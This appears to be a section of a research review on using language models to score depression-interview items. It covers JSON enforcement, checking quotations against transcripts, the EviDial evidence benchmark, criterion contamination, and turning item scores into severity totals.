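Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or improved accuracy in open models when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. Much of the gain came from their scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if it broke the requested format, even if it was correct JSON inside a code block. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K without masking and 86.7% with it, because almost none of its unmasked answers parsed. Qwen3.5 9B already produced valid JSON 98.2% of the time, and masking raised its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.9%. In *The Format Tax*, by contrast, software searched for the answer in any reply that couldn't be parsed, so a model gained little from better formatting.

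Even large models can become less accurate when valid JSON is enforced. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested models on generating records such as orders and invoices. Enforcement lowered the accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 from 92.5% to 35.0%, but raised another model's accuracy from 0% to 75%.

### Field names, field order and room to reason

Field names become part of the text a model uses to generate the rest of its answer, so they can work as instructions. Le replaced the name `steps` with "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps" in the enforced schema and changed nothing else. On GSM8K, the effect across seven models ranged from a gain of 7.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B to a loss of 12.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. When the prompt also contained the long name, the same Llama model scored 8 points above its starting level, so a mismatch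 between prompt and schema may have caused the loss. Results on harder problems were mostly inconclusive. None of these studies tested whether the name of a rationale field affects an item score.

Field order can affect accuracy too. If the model generates the score before the rationale, it can't go back and correct the score when the rationale turns up a mistake.

None of these experiments changed only the order of the two fields. The closest evidence comes from Fan's test of a schema with an answer field but no reasoning field. This schema lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on hard mathematics from 56.3% to 17.0%, and adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. Accuracy hardly changed for Sonnet and Haiku.

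*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) classifies clinical text with a "reason" of up to 600 characters before the label. Zhu and colleagues ask for the severity and frequency scores first and a short rationale after, although their prompts also call for step-by-step reasoning. Putting the rationale first is safer because it lets the model reason before it gives a score, but it doesn't prove that the rationale determined the score.

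Letting the model reason in free text before it writes JSON recovers most of the lost accuracy. When Fan told Haiku to reason first and format afterward, its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% without JSON. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% without JSON. *The Format Tax* tested using two calls, so that the model first answers freely and then converts its answer to the required format. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. A model's built-in thinking mode improved results in 43 but worsened them in 11.

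Requiring structured output can make answers less accurate, probably because it shortens the model's reasoning. In *The Format Tax*, 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Answers that were correct in free text most often became wrong when their length changed most, whether they got shorter or longer.

Using two calls takes roughly twice as many tokens. It also leaves the original written reasoning out of the JSON, so an auditor who sees only the JSON is reading a later rewrite. A team that uses this method should store both texts.

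### Whether these results apply to clinical scoring

None of these experiments on how formats affect answers tested clinical scoring. The closest is *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026), in which open models had to find medical terms in case reports and give each term one of 109 labels. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed terms and false finds. Enforcing the schema changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 in seven models. The highest F1 without task-specific training was only 0.337, which left plenty of room for improvement that enforcing valid JSON did not provide.

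Results on mathematics tasks probably overstate how much enforcing JSON harms item scoring. One missing step can ruin a long calculation, whereas scoring a PHQ-8 item mostly means finding a passage, estimating a number of days and matching an anchor. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick also expect smaller effects on simple extraction. But the effect is hard to predict even within one model. Fan's long schema raised Haiku's accuracy on law questions by 15 points and lowered it on physics questions by 13.

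Some clinical evidence suggests that the form of an answer matters. In Lin's study, models rated depression less accurately when they answered with letters instead of digits. That comparison did not involve enforced JSON, so a clinical team would have to score the same transcripts with and without enforcement to learn how it affects accuracy.

### A valid record can still be wrong

The evidence that valid JSON can contain wrong answers is clearer than the evidence on whether enforcing it makes answers worse. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four models on 300 restaurant orders with known correct records. With a structured-output mode, every record from every model matched the schema, but the share that was fully correct ranged from 2.0% to 81.3%. One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and the model ordered avocado in both. Another mentioned a peanut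 allergy and asked for satay noodles, and the model accepted the order.

Chavan found outputs that satisfied the schema without completing the task. One small model, asked to write an email, filled the body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which the schema accepted as text. A rationale field has the same weakness, because a schema can require a string of a certain length but cannot check whether it justifies a score of 2. The task also required a web search, and a different small model made only the search call, which was valid because the schema required only one call. A clinical schema that asks for a list of items without requiring all eight would also accept a record with the sleep item missing.

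Enforcing valid JSON can slightly reduce the accuracy of the values even as more records fit the schema. In *STAGE* (2026), a grammar raised the share of schema-valid records from an untrained Qwen3 4B by three points and lowered the accuracy of the values by two.

Verma's tests of tool use include cases where the right response is to make no call. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both produced only valid calls without enforcement, and adding it left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. But Llama correctly made no call in 79% of the cases where none was appropriate, and Mistral in only 46%. Valid output and good accuracy on answerable cases are therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when it should.

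### Repair and retry

Some repairs don't change the score, such as removing a stray sentence before the record or turning the text "2" into the number 2. In Zhu and colleagues' psychosis-risk study, automated repair raised Phi-3 medium's share of valid outputs from 29.8% to 91.8%. Other repairs produce a score that the model did not give, such as picking one number from "2-3", lowering a 5 to the permitted maximum of 3, or entering 0 for a missing item.

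Repairing a record that stops midway is especially risky. Han and colleagues repaired such records by keeping the complete entries and closing the brackets. In a questionnaire, the same repair would drop the last items, and a program that treats missing items as zeros would then report too low a total. For fields that affect safety, Li recommends asking for clarification instead of repairing automatically. An item on suicidal thoughts would be one such field.

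Retrying leaves each answer unedited but can bias which answers are kept. Suppose a model scores an item 3 in 40% of its attempts and 2 in the other 60%. The records with a 3 contain more quotations, so they more often hit the token limit or include a quotation mark that breaks the JSON. If half of them are valid, compared with 80% of the records with a 2, then only 29% of first valid records contain a 3, because the software discards a larger share of the higher scores.

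If the schema has no value for "cannot be scored", every abstention fails validation, and the software retries until the model guesses a number. A retry may also need a different prompt or more randomness, because a model that always chooses the most likely token tends to repeat its error. The accepted score is then produced under slightly different conditions from scores accepted on the first try.

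None of the studies here measured this bias. A team could look for it by keeping the rejected attempts and comparing any scores they contain with those in the accepted attempts.

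## Whether the quoted evidence is real, relevant and sufficient

A schema can require a quotation beside every score, but it can't verify that the participant said those words. Software can check this by searching the transcript. It is harder to decide whether a genuine quotation concerns the right person, symptom and period, and whether it is enough evidence to score the item.

### Matching a quotation to the transcript

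The open-source AI Psychiatrist pipeline searches for each quotation before the model scores anything, and its *Spec 053* gives the code. A full check has five steps.

1. Normalise both texts so that trivial differences don't matter. AI Psychiatrist's software turns curly quotation marks into straight ones, puts everything in lower case, removes tags such as `<laughter>` and shrinks each run of spaces to one.
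2. Search the transcript for the whole quotation as an unbroken string.
3. If that fails, find the most similar stretch of transcript and accept it if the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a chosen threshold.
4. Confirm that the participant said the matching words.
5. Keep the quotation, reject it or flag it for a person to read.

AI Psychiatrist leaves the approximate search off by default because it can accept paraphrases, and suggests a threshold of 0.85 when it is on. The code searches the whole transcript as one block of text and doesn't check who said the matching words.

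The pipeline deals with speakers earlier, during preprocessing. AI Psychiatrist's *DAIC-WOZ Transcript Preprocessing (Bias-Aware, Deterministic)* explains that one version of each transcript leaves out the lines of Ellie, the interviewer, partly because models can use her follow-up questions as a shortcut. The model then can't attribute her words to the participant, but it also can't see the questions that give short answers their meaning. When the project switched to this version, the share of items that received a score fell from 56.9% to 48.8% in runs without worked examples.

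Another version keeps the last question before each block of answers, so a speaker check is needed again. A program can run this check by storing a speaker label for every line and looking up the line that contains the match. The original transcripts of three of the 189 sessions have no interviewer lines, so their questions can't be restored from the text.

These invented examples show what an exact search does with some common errors.

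| Words in the transcript | Excerpt in the record | Exact search | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm up half the night, most nights" | "I'm awake half the night, most nights" | Rejects | Harmless paraphrase |
| "I can't sleep" and, later, about work, "every single night" | "I can't sleep every single night" | Rejects | The model stitched two remarks together |
| "I can sleep at night" | "I can't sleep at night" | Rejects | The excerpt reverses the meaning |
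| "I wouldn't say I feel hopeless" | "I feel hopeless" | Accepts | The model cut off the denial |
| "I can eat", where the participant really said "I can't eat" | "I can eat" | Accepts | The transcript is wrong |

An approximate search may match the paraphrase, but it can also accept a quotation whose meaning has been reversed, which is worse. The two sentences about sleeping at night differ by only two characters and have a similarity of about 0.91, so a threshold of 0.85 would accept the reversed version. Near matches are better shown to a person than accepted automatically.

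Very short excerpts match too easily even in an exact search. AI Psychiatrist's code doesn't require excerpts to match whole words, so the excerpt "no" would match the middle of "know".

A text search can't catch the last error in the table, because the model correctly copied a transcript that was itself wrong. Mor Naim, writing about recorded conversations in behavioural health, lists misidentified words, speaker misattribution and stray speech from hallways and television among the faults of automatic transcription. If the transcription software attributes the interviewer's sentence to the patient, a speaker check will confirm the wrong speaker, and someone has to listen to the recording to find the error.

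### What a high rejection rate means

In the AI Psychiatrist run where the search failed for 49.5% of the extracted quotations, only 105 of the 328 participant-item pairs (32.0%) kept at least one quotation. AI Psychiatrist's *Why Few-Shot May Not Beat Zero-Shot* (2026) reports that 61.3% of items had one in an earlier run without the search, though the two runs also differed in other ways.

The 49.5% of quotations that were rejected may include paraphrases and separate remarks joined together as well as inventions, so the figure can't be read as the rate at which the model invents quotations. The project has not published a breakdown, and one can't be worked out from its logs. To keep restricted interview text out of them, the software records only the length of each rejected quotation and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. A researcher with access to the interviews could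 compare a sample of rejected quotations with the transcripts and count how many have no basis in them.

How the software handles rejected quotations can also affect its measured accuracy. AI Psychiatrist's *Complete Run History & Statistical Analysis* describes a run in which the software dropped 5 of the 41 participants because all their quotations were rejected. The average item error without worked examples was 0.534 for the remaining 36, compared with 0.572 in the next run, which included all 41. Other changes between the runs may explain some of the difference, but leaving out the participants with the worst evidence can easily make a system look better than it is. The software now records the failure and continues with an empty list of quotations.

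AI Psychiatrist's *Evidence Extraction Mechanism* says that an item left with no quotations should get "N/A". The published figures suggest that this often doesn't happen. In the run where 105 items kept a quotation, the model scored 48.5% of the 328 items, or about 159, when given no worked examples. At least 54 of those scores, roughly a third, therefore had no matched quotation behind them. The model can still score such items because the scoring call includes the whole transcript. Some of these scores may rest on a real remark that the model paraphrased, but an auditor couldn't find that remark from the checked quotations. Software could enforce the rule by changing the score to "N/A" whenever no quotation survives.

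### Which statements count as evidence

A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, for example if it describes the patient's mother instead of the patient. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how often depression interviews contain enough relevant evidence to reach a conclusion about a symptom. Their main analysis covers eight symptoms for each of 72 patients from PDCH, a collection of Chinese psychiatric interviews scored on the 17-item HAMD, and 271 participants from E-DAIC. This gives 2,744 participant-symptom pairs, which they call cells.

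The test for each cell is whether the transcript shows that the symptom is present (an item score above 0) or absent. This is easier than choosing between a 1 and a 2, so a transcript that passes may still not support a particular score.

Xu and colleagues use four binding tests to decide which statements count.

- **Subject.** The statement has to be about the participant, so "My mother can't sleep at all" doesn't count.
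- **Time.** It has to concern the period that the questionnaire covers. Insomnia in college says nothing about the last two weeks.
- **Scope.** It has to cover enough of the symptom. Trouble falling asleep is enough to show a sleep problem, but "I fall asleep easily" doesn't rule one out, because the participant might wake during the night or sleep too much.
- **Withdrawal.** A later correction cancels an earlier statement. If a participant describes sleeping badly this week and then explains that they meant last month, the first remark no longer counts.

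The statements that remain put the cell into one of four evidence states. The examples are again invented.

| State | Definition | Example for sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No statement passes the tests | The participant talks only about a brother's insomnia |
| Partial | Some evidence remains, but the symptom could still be present or absent | "My sleep's been a bit odd lately" |
| Conflicting | The remaining statements contradict each other | "I've slept fine all week", then "I've been awake every night this week" |
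| Sufficient | The remaining statements fit only one answer | "I've been lying awake until three all week" |

"Absent" means that relevant evidence about the symptom is missing, not that the participant doesn't have the symptom. A participant could talk about sleep for ten minutes and the sleep cell would still be marked "absent" if every remark was about another person or another year.

### How much evidence the interviews contain

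Xu and colleagues had language models judge the cells and combined the judgements with a statistical model. Evidence was absent in 42.6% of cells and partial in 40.2%, so 82.8% lacked sufficient evidence. Another 17.1% had sufficient evidence that a symptom was present, but none had sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent. No cell had conflicting evidence.

The two collections differ so much that the combined figure describes neither. Evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of PDCH cells but only 1.9% of E-DAIC cells, or about 41 out of 2,168. E-DAIC dominates the combined figure because it supplies 79% of all cells. Weighting the two collections equally would raise the figure to 38%.

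Differences between the interviews probably explain much of this gap. The PDCH interviews are diagnostic interviews at a hospital, with a median of 276 recorded speaking turns. The E-DAIC transcripts have a median of 60, and Ellie's questions don't follow the PHQ-8. The hospital patients also probably have more symptoms, and the scope test makes it easier to establish that a symptom is present than that it is absent. But the datasets also differ in language, questionnaire and text preparation, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reformat the E-DAIC transcripts and have not independently verified that this preserved the clinical meaning.

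Evidence was often insufficient even for symptoms that participants scored as present. Among cells with an item score above 0, 76.0% lacked sufficient evidence, compared with 91.7% of cells with a score of 0.

In another 100 cells, the judges found sufficient evidence of a symptom with an item score of 0. Since E-DAIC had only about 41 sufficient cells, at least 59 of these 100 must come from PDCH, where the reference is a clinician-rated scale. Either the clinicians had reasons to discount what the patients said, or the model judges accepted evidence too easily.

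### Correct answers without support

Suppose a participant never mentions sleep and has a questionnaire score of 0 for it. A model that answers "no sleep problem" gets credit for a correct prediction, although nothing in the interview justifies it. It might simply have learned that most people in the collection score 0. Xu and colleagues measure this with the unsupported-correct rate, or UCR:

`UCR = (U + D) / (N − R)`

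"Correct" means only that the answer matches the questionnaire. U is the number of correct answers for which the evidence is absent, partial or conflicting. D is the number of correct answers for which the transcript contains sufficient evidence of the opposite. N is the number of planned predictions, and R is the number of predictions for which the judges couldn't determine the evidence state.

The study tested three models on 87 cells from 76 participants. When asked directly and allowed to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 83 of the 87 and got 52 right. Of those 52 correct answers, 10 were supported and 42 were not, and R was zero. The UCR is therefore 42 of the 87 planned predictions, or 48.3%. Among correct answers, the unsupported share is 42 of 52, or 80.8%.

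The choice of denominator matters because the UCR can fall even when a model makes no better use of the evidence. A model that abstains, crashes or answers wrongly more often will have fewer unsupported correct answers. Measuring the share of correct answers that are unsupported avoids some of this problem, but it gives no credit to a model that abstains sensibly.

GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-plus each got 52 cells right, but 42 of GPT-5-mini's correct answers lacked support, as did 43 from each of the other two. All three were right on the same 42 cells. The transcript contained sufficient evidence for the answer in only 8 of those cells. In another 6 it contained sufficient evidence for the opposite answer, so the models matched the questionnaire but contradicted the interview.

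These results are close to what we would expect if correctness had little to do with evidence. Across the whole benchmark, 82.8% of cells lack sufficient evidence, and with the direct question, 80.8% to 82.7% of correct answers lacked it too. However, the 87 cells may not be typical of the whole benchmark, and the comparison can't show how any model reached its answers.

### What quotations, gates and structured answers changed

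Xu and colleagues then tried three other prompts. The first required the model to give a decisive quotation and check its subject, time and scope. The second added a sufficiency gate, an instruction to abstain if the model judges the context insufficient. The third required a structured answer containing the evidence, the evidence state and the direction of the finding, and told the model to abstain unless the state was "sufficient". The counts below are for GPT-5-mini and are calculated from the published rates.

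| Prompt | Answered, out of 87 | Correct | Correct but unsupported | Correct and supported | UCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 83 | 52 | 42 | 10 | 48.3% |
| Quotation required | 71 | 52 | 41 | 11 | 47.1% |
| Sufficiency gate | 59 | 45 | 35 | 10 | 40.2% |
| Structured answer | 46 | 36 | 32 | 4 | 36.8% |

Requiring a quotation barely changed the result. Across the three models, the UCR ranged from 47.1% to 54.0% with this prompt, compared with 48.3% to 49.4% for the direct question. A model can nearly always find something to quote, but requiring a quotation can't add evidence that the interview lacks. A filled evidence field in any record may therefore give a reader more confidence than the answer deserves.

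The sufficiency gate worked better. With it, Gemini answered 30 cells instead of 82, and its correct but unsupported answers fell from 43 to 18. Its correct and supported answers fell only from 9 to 8, so the gate removed mostly answers that lacked support. GPT-5-mini gave 10 correct and supported answers both with and without the gate.

Even so, between 69.2% and 77.8% of the correct answers that passed the gate lacked sufficient evidence by the benchmark's standard, so the models judged sufficiency too leniently. The gate also left many cells unanswered, with the three models answering between 34.5% and 67.8% of them.

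Results from the structured-answer prompt show that the UCR can be misleading by itself. GPT-5-mini had its lowest UCR with this prompt, but its supported correct answers also fell, from 10 to 4. Gemini's UCR fell from 49.4% to 35.6% because it made more mistakes. It abstained on only one cell, but its correct answers fell from 52 to 32, and only one of the 32 had sufficient support.

AI Psychiatrist tested the opposite trade-off with its proposal to let the model infer frequency from ordinary language. When the model was given no worked examples, this raised the share of items scored from 50.0% to 60.1% and the average item error from 0.608 to 0.703. The project still treats the setting as experimental. The added items are probably those for which the interviews contain the least evidence.

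### How far to trust the EviDial figures

The model audit covers only 87 cells, with one run for each prompt, and GPT-5-mini's UCR of 48.3% has a 95% interval from 38% to 59%. Xu and colleagues used lightweight models and say that the results don't support a ranking. A stronger model might recognise more cases in which it should abstain, or find evidence that a weaker one misses, but it can't find a statement that the participant never made.

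A more serious problem is the strict standard for absence. No cell counted as having sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent, so every correct answer of "no symptom" counted as unsupported. That is fair when the subject never came up, but it seems too strict when a participant answers a general question about sleep with "I sleep fine", which many clinicians would accept as a denial.

The model judges may also have missed denials that met the standard. When Xu and colleagues inserted explicit denials into transcripts, Gemini recognised sufficient evidence of absence in 10 of 16 valid judgements and Claude in none of 5. Combining the original judgements by simply taking the most common one produced six cells with sufficient evidence of absence, whereas the statistical model produced none.

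The judges also did badly on other edited transcripts. In some, the researchers deleted the supporting remarks, which should change the state to "absent". In others, they added a distracting remark about another person, which should change nothing. No judge came near the required 85%, and the best result on any group of edits was 20 out of 61. With the added remarks, Claude succeeded in 2 of 11 cases, and Gemini and Qwen in none. Technical faults caused some of the early failures, but accuracy stayed below the threshold after the researchers fixed the faults. Human annotators recovered the intended states 80% to 92% of the time.

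Coverage was uneven too. The judges gave 5,240 valid judgements for 2,744 cells, fewer than two per cell on average. Only Qwen and Claude judged the Chinese PDCH interviews, and Claude gave a valid judgement for 267 of the 576 cells, so more than half of these cells have at most one valid judgement. This makes the 74.1% figure less secure than it looks.

Agreement between judges is less reassuring when their errors are correlated. Xu and colleagues examined this in an older set of judgements, in which five model-based procedures rated 5,283 cells and all agreed on 73.1% of them. The researchers calculated a participation ratio, which would be 5 if the five judges' votes were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical. The ratio was 1.40, and they conclude that the five judges provide roughly as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

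Their own appendix weakens that interpretation. Five good judges who rate the same cells should agree often because they are usually right. If each had a 5% chance of error on a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers, and the errors were independent, the correlation between their votes would be 0.81. The ratio would then be 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.81²), or 1.38, close to the observed figure. A low ratio is therefore compatible with shared errors but doesn't prove them. The edited transcripts are better evidence that the judges are unreliable, because the right answers there were known.

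The human check gives the main result some independent support. Two annotators, working blind, labelled 120 cells, and a third person settled their disagreements. The resulting labels matched the combined model judgements 76.5% of the time. When Xu and colleagues rescored the overlapping part of the model audit with the human labels, the unsupported share of correct answers averaged 79.1%, down from 81.8%. The largest change across the 12 combinations of model and prompt was 4.9 points.

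But the annotators applied the same definitions as the model judges, so their agreement can't show that the standard for absence is reasonable. In an earlier comparison on 29 cells, agreement between human and model labels ranged from 27.6% to 79.3%, depending on how the researchers interpreted the rule about time.

The finding that E-DAIC interviews rarely contain enough information to determine a PHQ-8 item score is more reliable than any of these exact rates. It is also consistent with the AI Psychiatrist team's view of closely related interviews.

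### Interviews that ask the questionnaire's own questions

Asking about every symptom is one remedy for missing evidence. This makes scores easier to support, but it changes what a high accuracy figure means. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* tested the difference with 110 people recruited at a university, who each gave two interviews in one session.

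The first interview was a life history with 31 broad questions about work, relationships, health and the future. The second had ten yes-or-no questions about depression in the past two weeks, and the answers supplied the reference scores. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 70B then predicted the same ten answers from each transcript. The researchers call the second interview a "Mirror" condition because its transcript comes from the same questions that produced the reference scores.

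These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Measure | Diagnostic interview | Life-history interview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no answers | 97% | 79% |
| Reported symptoms that were present | 90% | 37% |
| Present symptoms that the model reported | 88% | 40% |
| Correlation with the interview's symptom count | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with the participant's own PHQ-9 total | 0.53 | 0.55 |

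The other figures imply that only about one symptom in six or seven was present, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with the 79% reported. The model could still use the life-history interviews to rank people by severity fairly well, but it was often wrong about which symptoms they had, and those errors matter more for item scoring.

The central result is in the last row of the table. For that comparison, the researchers also gave the models the PHQ-9 questions and compared the predicted severity with the questionnaire that participants had filled in separately. The diagnostic interview's advantage over the life history disappeared. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.54 from the diagnostic interview and 0.49 from the life history, and for LLaMA they were 0.50 and 0.51. The diagnostic interview's own symptom count correlated with the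 PHQ-9 at only 0.58, so a model had little room to do better.

The "Mirror" study attributes the near-perfect results to criterion contamination, meaning that the predictor and the outcome come from the same source. If an interviewer asks "Have you had trouble sleeping?", hears "yes" and records a 1, a model that reads the exchange and returns a 1 has shown that it can act as a second scorer, but not that it could detect the problem in an ordinary conversation. The study therefore treats such results as tests of reliability (agreement between raters of the same material) rather than validity.

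This applies to several accuracy figures in the field, including those of Kebe and colleagues, whose models read MADRS interviews and predicted the resulting MADRS scores. The models' errors are a fair guide to how well a model would score another MADRS interview, but a poor one to how it would do with a routine appointment. A clinic that already conducts structured interviews and wants a second rater needs evidence from such interviews, so contamination is a problem only when someone uses the figures to make claims beyond them.

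The drop may be larger or smaller in other settings. The sample was small and came from a university, the models were older, and the diagnostic transcript is unusually easy to score because its questions are yes-or-no. A MADRS interview leaves more to the rater's judgement.

The researchers compared the passages that GPT-4 Turbo had cited from the life-history interviews for its "yes" answers with the reference scores, and found 249 passages behind correct answers and 331 behind false ones. Many of the 331 passages concerned distress that was over or improving, which EviDial's time test would exclude. Changing low-confidence "yes" answers to "no" raised the correlation with the symptom count from 0.57 to 0.64, so low confidence helped to identify some of the weak evidence.

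The model made errors in both directions on appetite. One participant described eating a lot on some days and having only coffee on others, and the model reported a symptom that the diagnostic interview didn't confirm. Another described healthy eating and no fussiness about food, so the model reported no appetite problem. In the diagnostic interview that followed, the same person said their appetite had changed. The evaluation counted the model's answer as an error, although the model had read the first interview correctly.

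## From item scores to totals and severity categories

Even when an interview covers every symptom, the model still has to score each one, and those scores then have to be converted into a total and a severity category. Errors in the item scores can cancel out in the total, or they can move a patient from "mild" to "moderate".

### How closely item scores match a clinician's

Kim and colleagues compared item scores with ratings that psychiatrists made during real interviews. Between April 2024 and May 2025, three psychiatrists who specialise in cancer patients interviewed 101 adults at three South Korean hospitals. Of these patients, 88 were women and 70 had breast cancer. The psychiatrists scored 39 items from 0 to 3, covering 29 psychiatric symptoms, four physical symptoms and six kinds of interference with daily life. They entered each score in an app that time-stamped it, linking it to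 a passage of the recording. Faulty audio ruled out eight ratings, leaving 3,931.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read the whole Korean transcript along with the time-stamped passages and returned a JSON record with a score and a short rationale for every item. If a record was incomplete or broke the schema, the researchers repeated the request and kept the first valid answer.

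A single rubric covered all 39 items. Each score depended on how often the symptom occurred, how long it lasted and how much it affected daily life over the last one to two weeks, and a score of 2 or 3 counted as clinically significant. The researchers had also tried a separate description for each symptom, but the shared rubric produced more consistent scoring in a pilot.

| Compared with the psychiatrists | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
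|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| Identical scores | 84.3% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| Significant items that the model also scored 2 or 3 | 85.7% | 87.9% | 82.5% |
| Other items that the model also scored 0 or 1 | 95.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Items wrongly moved up to 2 or 3 | 142 | 211 | 225 |
| Items wrongly moved down to 0 or 1 | 106 | 90 | 130 |

These ICCs come from a stricter version of the statistic than Chen and colleagues used for the BPRS. Another psychiatrist re-rated 15 patients sampled without regard to severity, and the ICC with the original ratings was 0.899. GPT-4o therefore came fairly close to the agreement between human raters.

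Some features of the study make the task easier than it would be in a clinic. The models received time stamps marking where the psychiatrist had found the evidence, which ordinary transcripts lack. The ICC also pools all 39 items, so a model's ICC rises somewhat if it simply gives higher scores to symptoms that are common in cancer patients than to rare ones. And 53.6% of the psychiatrists' scores were 0, which makes exact agreement easier.

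All three models wrongly scored items as significant (2 or above) more often than they missed significant ones. This is partly because the psychiatrists scored only 743 items as significant and about four times as many below 2. GPT-4o wrongly scored 4.5% of the items below 2 as significant but missed 14.3% of the significant ones.

The models added more symptoms than they missed. On average, GPT-4o reported about 0.4 more significant symptoms per patient than the psychiatrists, Gemini 0.9 more and Claude 1.2 more. The difference was statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues' models also over-rated symptoms in psychosis-risk interviews.

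### Why the models and psychiatrists disagreed

One psychiatrist, who did not know which model had given each score, then reviewed all 904 cases in which a model's score and the original psychiatrist's fell on opposite sides of the cutoff. A second reviewer checked 150 of these cases and largely agreed with the first about which were ambiguous, with a kappa of 0.82.

| Result of the review | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
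|---|---|---|---|
| All mismatches | 248 | 301 | 355 |
| Ambiguous | 97 (39.1%) | 88 (29.2%) | 118 (33.2%) |
| Definite model errors | 151 | 213 | 237 |
| Definite errors, too high / too low | 73 / 78 | 145 / 68 | 141 / 96 |
| Definite errors from misapplied scoring criteria | 76 (50%) | 89 (42%) | 94 (40%) |
| Definite errors from misread indirect cues | 32 (21%) | 69 (32%) | 88 (37%) |

A mismatch counted as ambiguous if the transcript didn't contain enough clear evidence to show who was right. The original psychiatrists may still have had good reasons for their scores, because they could see the patient's face and hear their tone of voice.

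The counts also show that the models didn't follow one instruction very well. The prompt allowed a score of 2 or 3 only when the transcript contained clear evidence, yet the model gave the higher score in 219 of the 303 ambiguous cases. If the reviewer was right that the evidence was unclear, all 219 scores broke the rule.

Misapplied criteria were the most common kind of definite error for every model. In these errors, the model found the right symptom but misjudged its frequency, duration or effect on daily life. For example, it might give a 2 for anxiety to a hypothetical patient who feels anxious for an hour before each scan but is otherwise fine. Kim and colleagues suggest testing prompts that define the cut-offs more clearly. Their shared rubric may have contributed to these errors, since it doesn't describe what a 2 looks like for any particular symptom. Descriptions written for each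 MADRS item lowered the error in Kebe and colleagues' tests.

The next largest group of errors came from missing indirect cues. A patient who says "I haven't bothered buying a winter coat" may be hinting that she doesn't expect to live until winter. Claude scored too low in 44 cases because it missed such cues, and Gemini in 71. Another 7 to 12 errors per model came from confusing physical symptoms with psychiatric ones. This matters in cancer care because chemotherapy can cause tiredness and poor appetite in patients who aren't depressed.

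The reviewer read the model's rationale alongside the transcript, so a persuasive rationale could have made an error look ambiguous. The review also left out disagreements that didn't cross the line between 1 and 2, such as a 0 against a 1 or a 2 against a 3. On a scale that adds up its items, these change the total just as much as a 1 against a 2. In a separate automated grading of the rationales, scores that fit their rationales less well tended to have larger errors.

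### Three routes to a category

There are three ways to get from an interview to a severity category.

- The model scores the items, and ordinary code adds them up and looks up the category.
- The model scores the items and also does the addition.
- The model gives a total or a category directly, without reporting item scores.

*Words Are the Voice of the Mind* (2026) uses a language model to score each item of a depression questionnaire from people's social media posts, rather than from interviews, and to list the supporting posts. Code then adds the item scores into a total from 0 to 63 and uses fixed cut-offs to label it "minimal" (up to 13), "mild" (14 to 19), "moderate" (20 to 28) or "severe" (29 and above). Anyone with the item scores can repeat the calculation and see which item raised the total into a higher category.

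Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, tested having the model add up the item scores itself. Three senior psychiatric nurses wrote ten patient scripts with totals between 2 and 27 on the 21-item Hamilton scale. In each interview, one nurse played the patient and another scored the patient without seeing the scripted scores. GPT-4o then scored each Chinese transcript three times, in separate chats.

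GPT-4o added up its own item scores wrongly in six of the ten cases in the first round, four in the second and none in the third. The prompt was the same each time, so the improvement was probably luck. This was in November 2024, and newer models should rarely fail to add 21 small numbers. But there is little reason to risk even a rare error when code can do the sum.

GPT-4o also gave five scores of 3 on insomnia and bodily-symptom items that only go up to 2. A schema would have blocked these.

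GPT-4o's average totals had an ICC of 0.974 with the scripts, compared with 0.992 for the human experts. But it agreed perfectly with the scripts on only 2 of the 21 items, while the experts did so on 11. It gave every patient a 0 for weight loss, even though the scripted scores varied, so its agreement on that item was zero. Some of its totals differed from the script by as much as six points. The ICC could still be high because the scripts ranged from almost no symptoms to severe depression, so even a six-point error seldom made a very ill patient look healthy.

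Errors in different items can also cancel out in the total. In Kebe and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 72B was off by an average of 0.74 points on each of the ten MADRS items. If all the errors had gone in the same direction, the average total would have been off by 7.4 points, but it was off by only 3.8. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the item scores are right, and even weaker evidence that the rationales beside them are.

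### Whether adding up the items is more accurate

Comparisons between summed items and direct totals give mixed results. For all 25 models that Kebe and colleagues tested, summing the item scores in code gave a lower average error than asking the model for a total. The error fell from 6.8 to 3.8 points for GPT OSS 120B and from 21.1 to 4.0 for the reasoning model QwQ 32B. Direct totals were worse even when reasoning models worked through the items and added them before answering. But the models read different text for the two methods, so summing in code may not explain the whole difference.

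For the larger models, the benefit of summing item scores nearly disappears if the aim is only to find patients with at least moderate depression (a total of 20 or more). Summing raised the F1 of Qwen 2.5 72B from 0.86 to 0.87 and left Llama 3.3 70B at 0.86. An error of a few points changes the category only for patients near the cut-off. Small models gained more; the F1 of Qwen 3 1.7B, for example, rose from 0.57 to 0.78.

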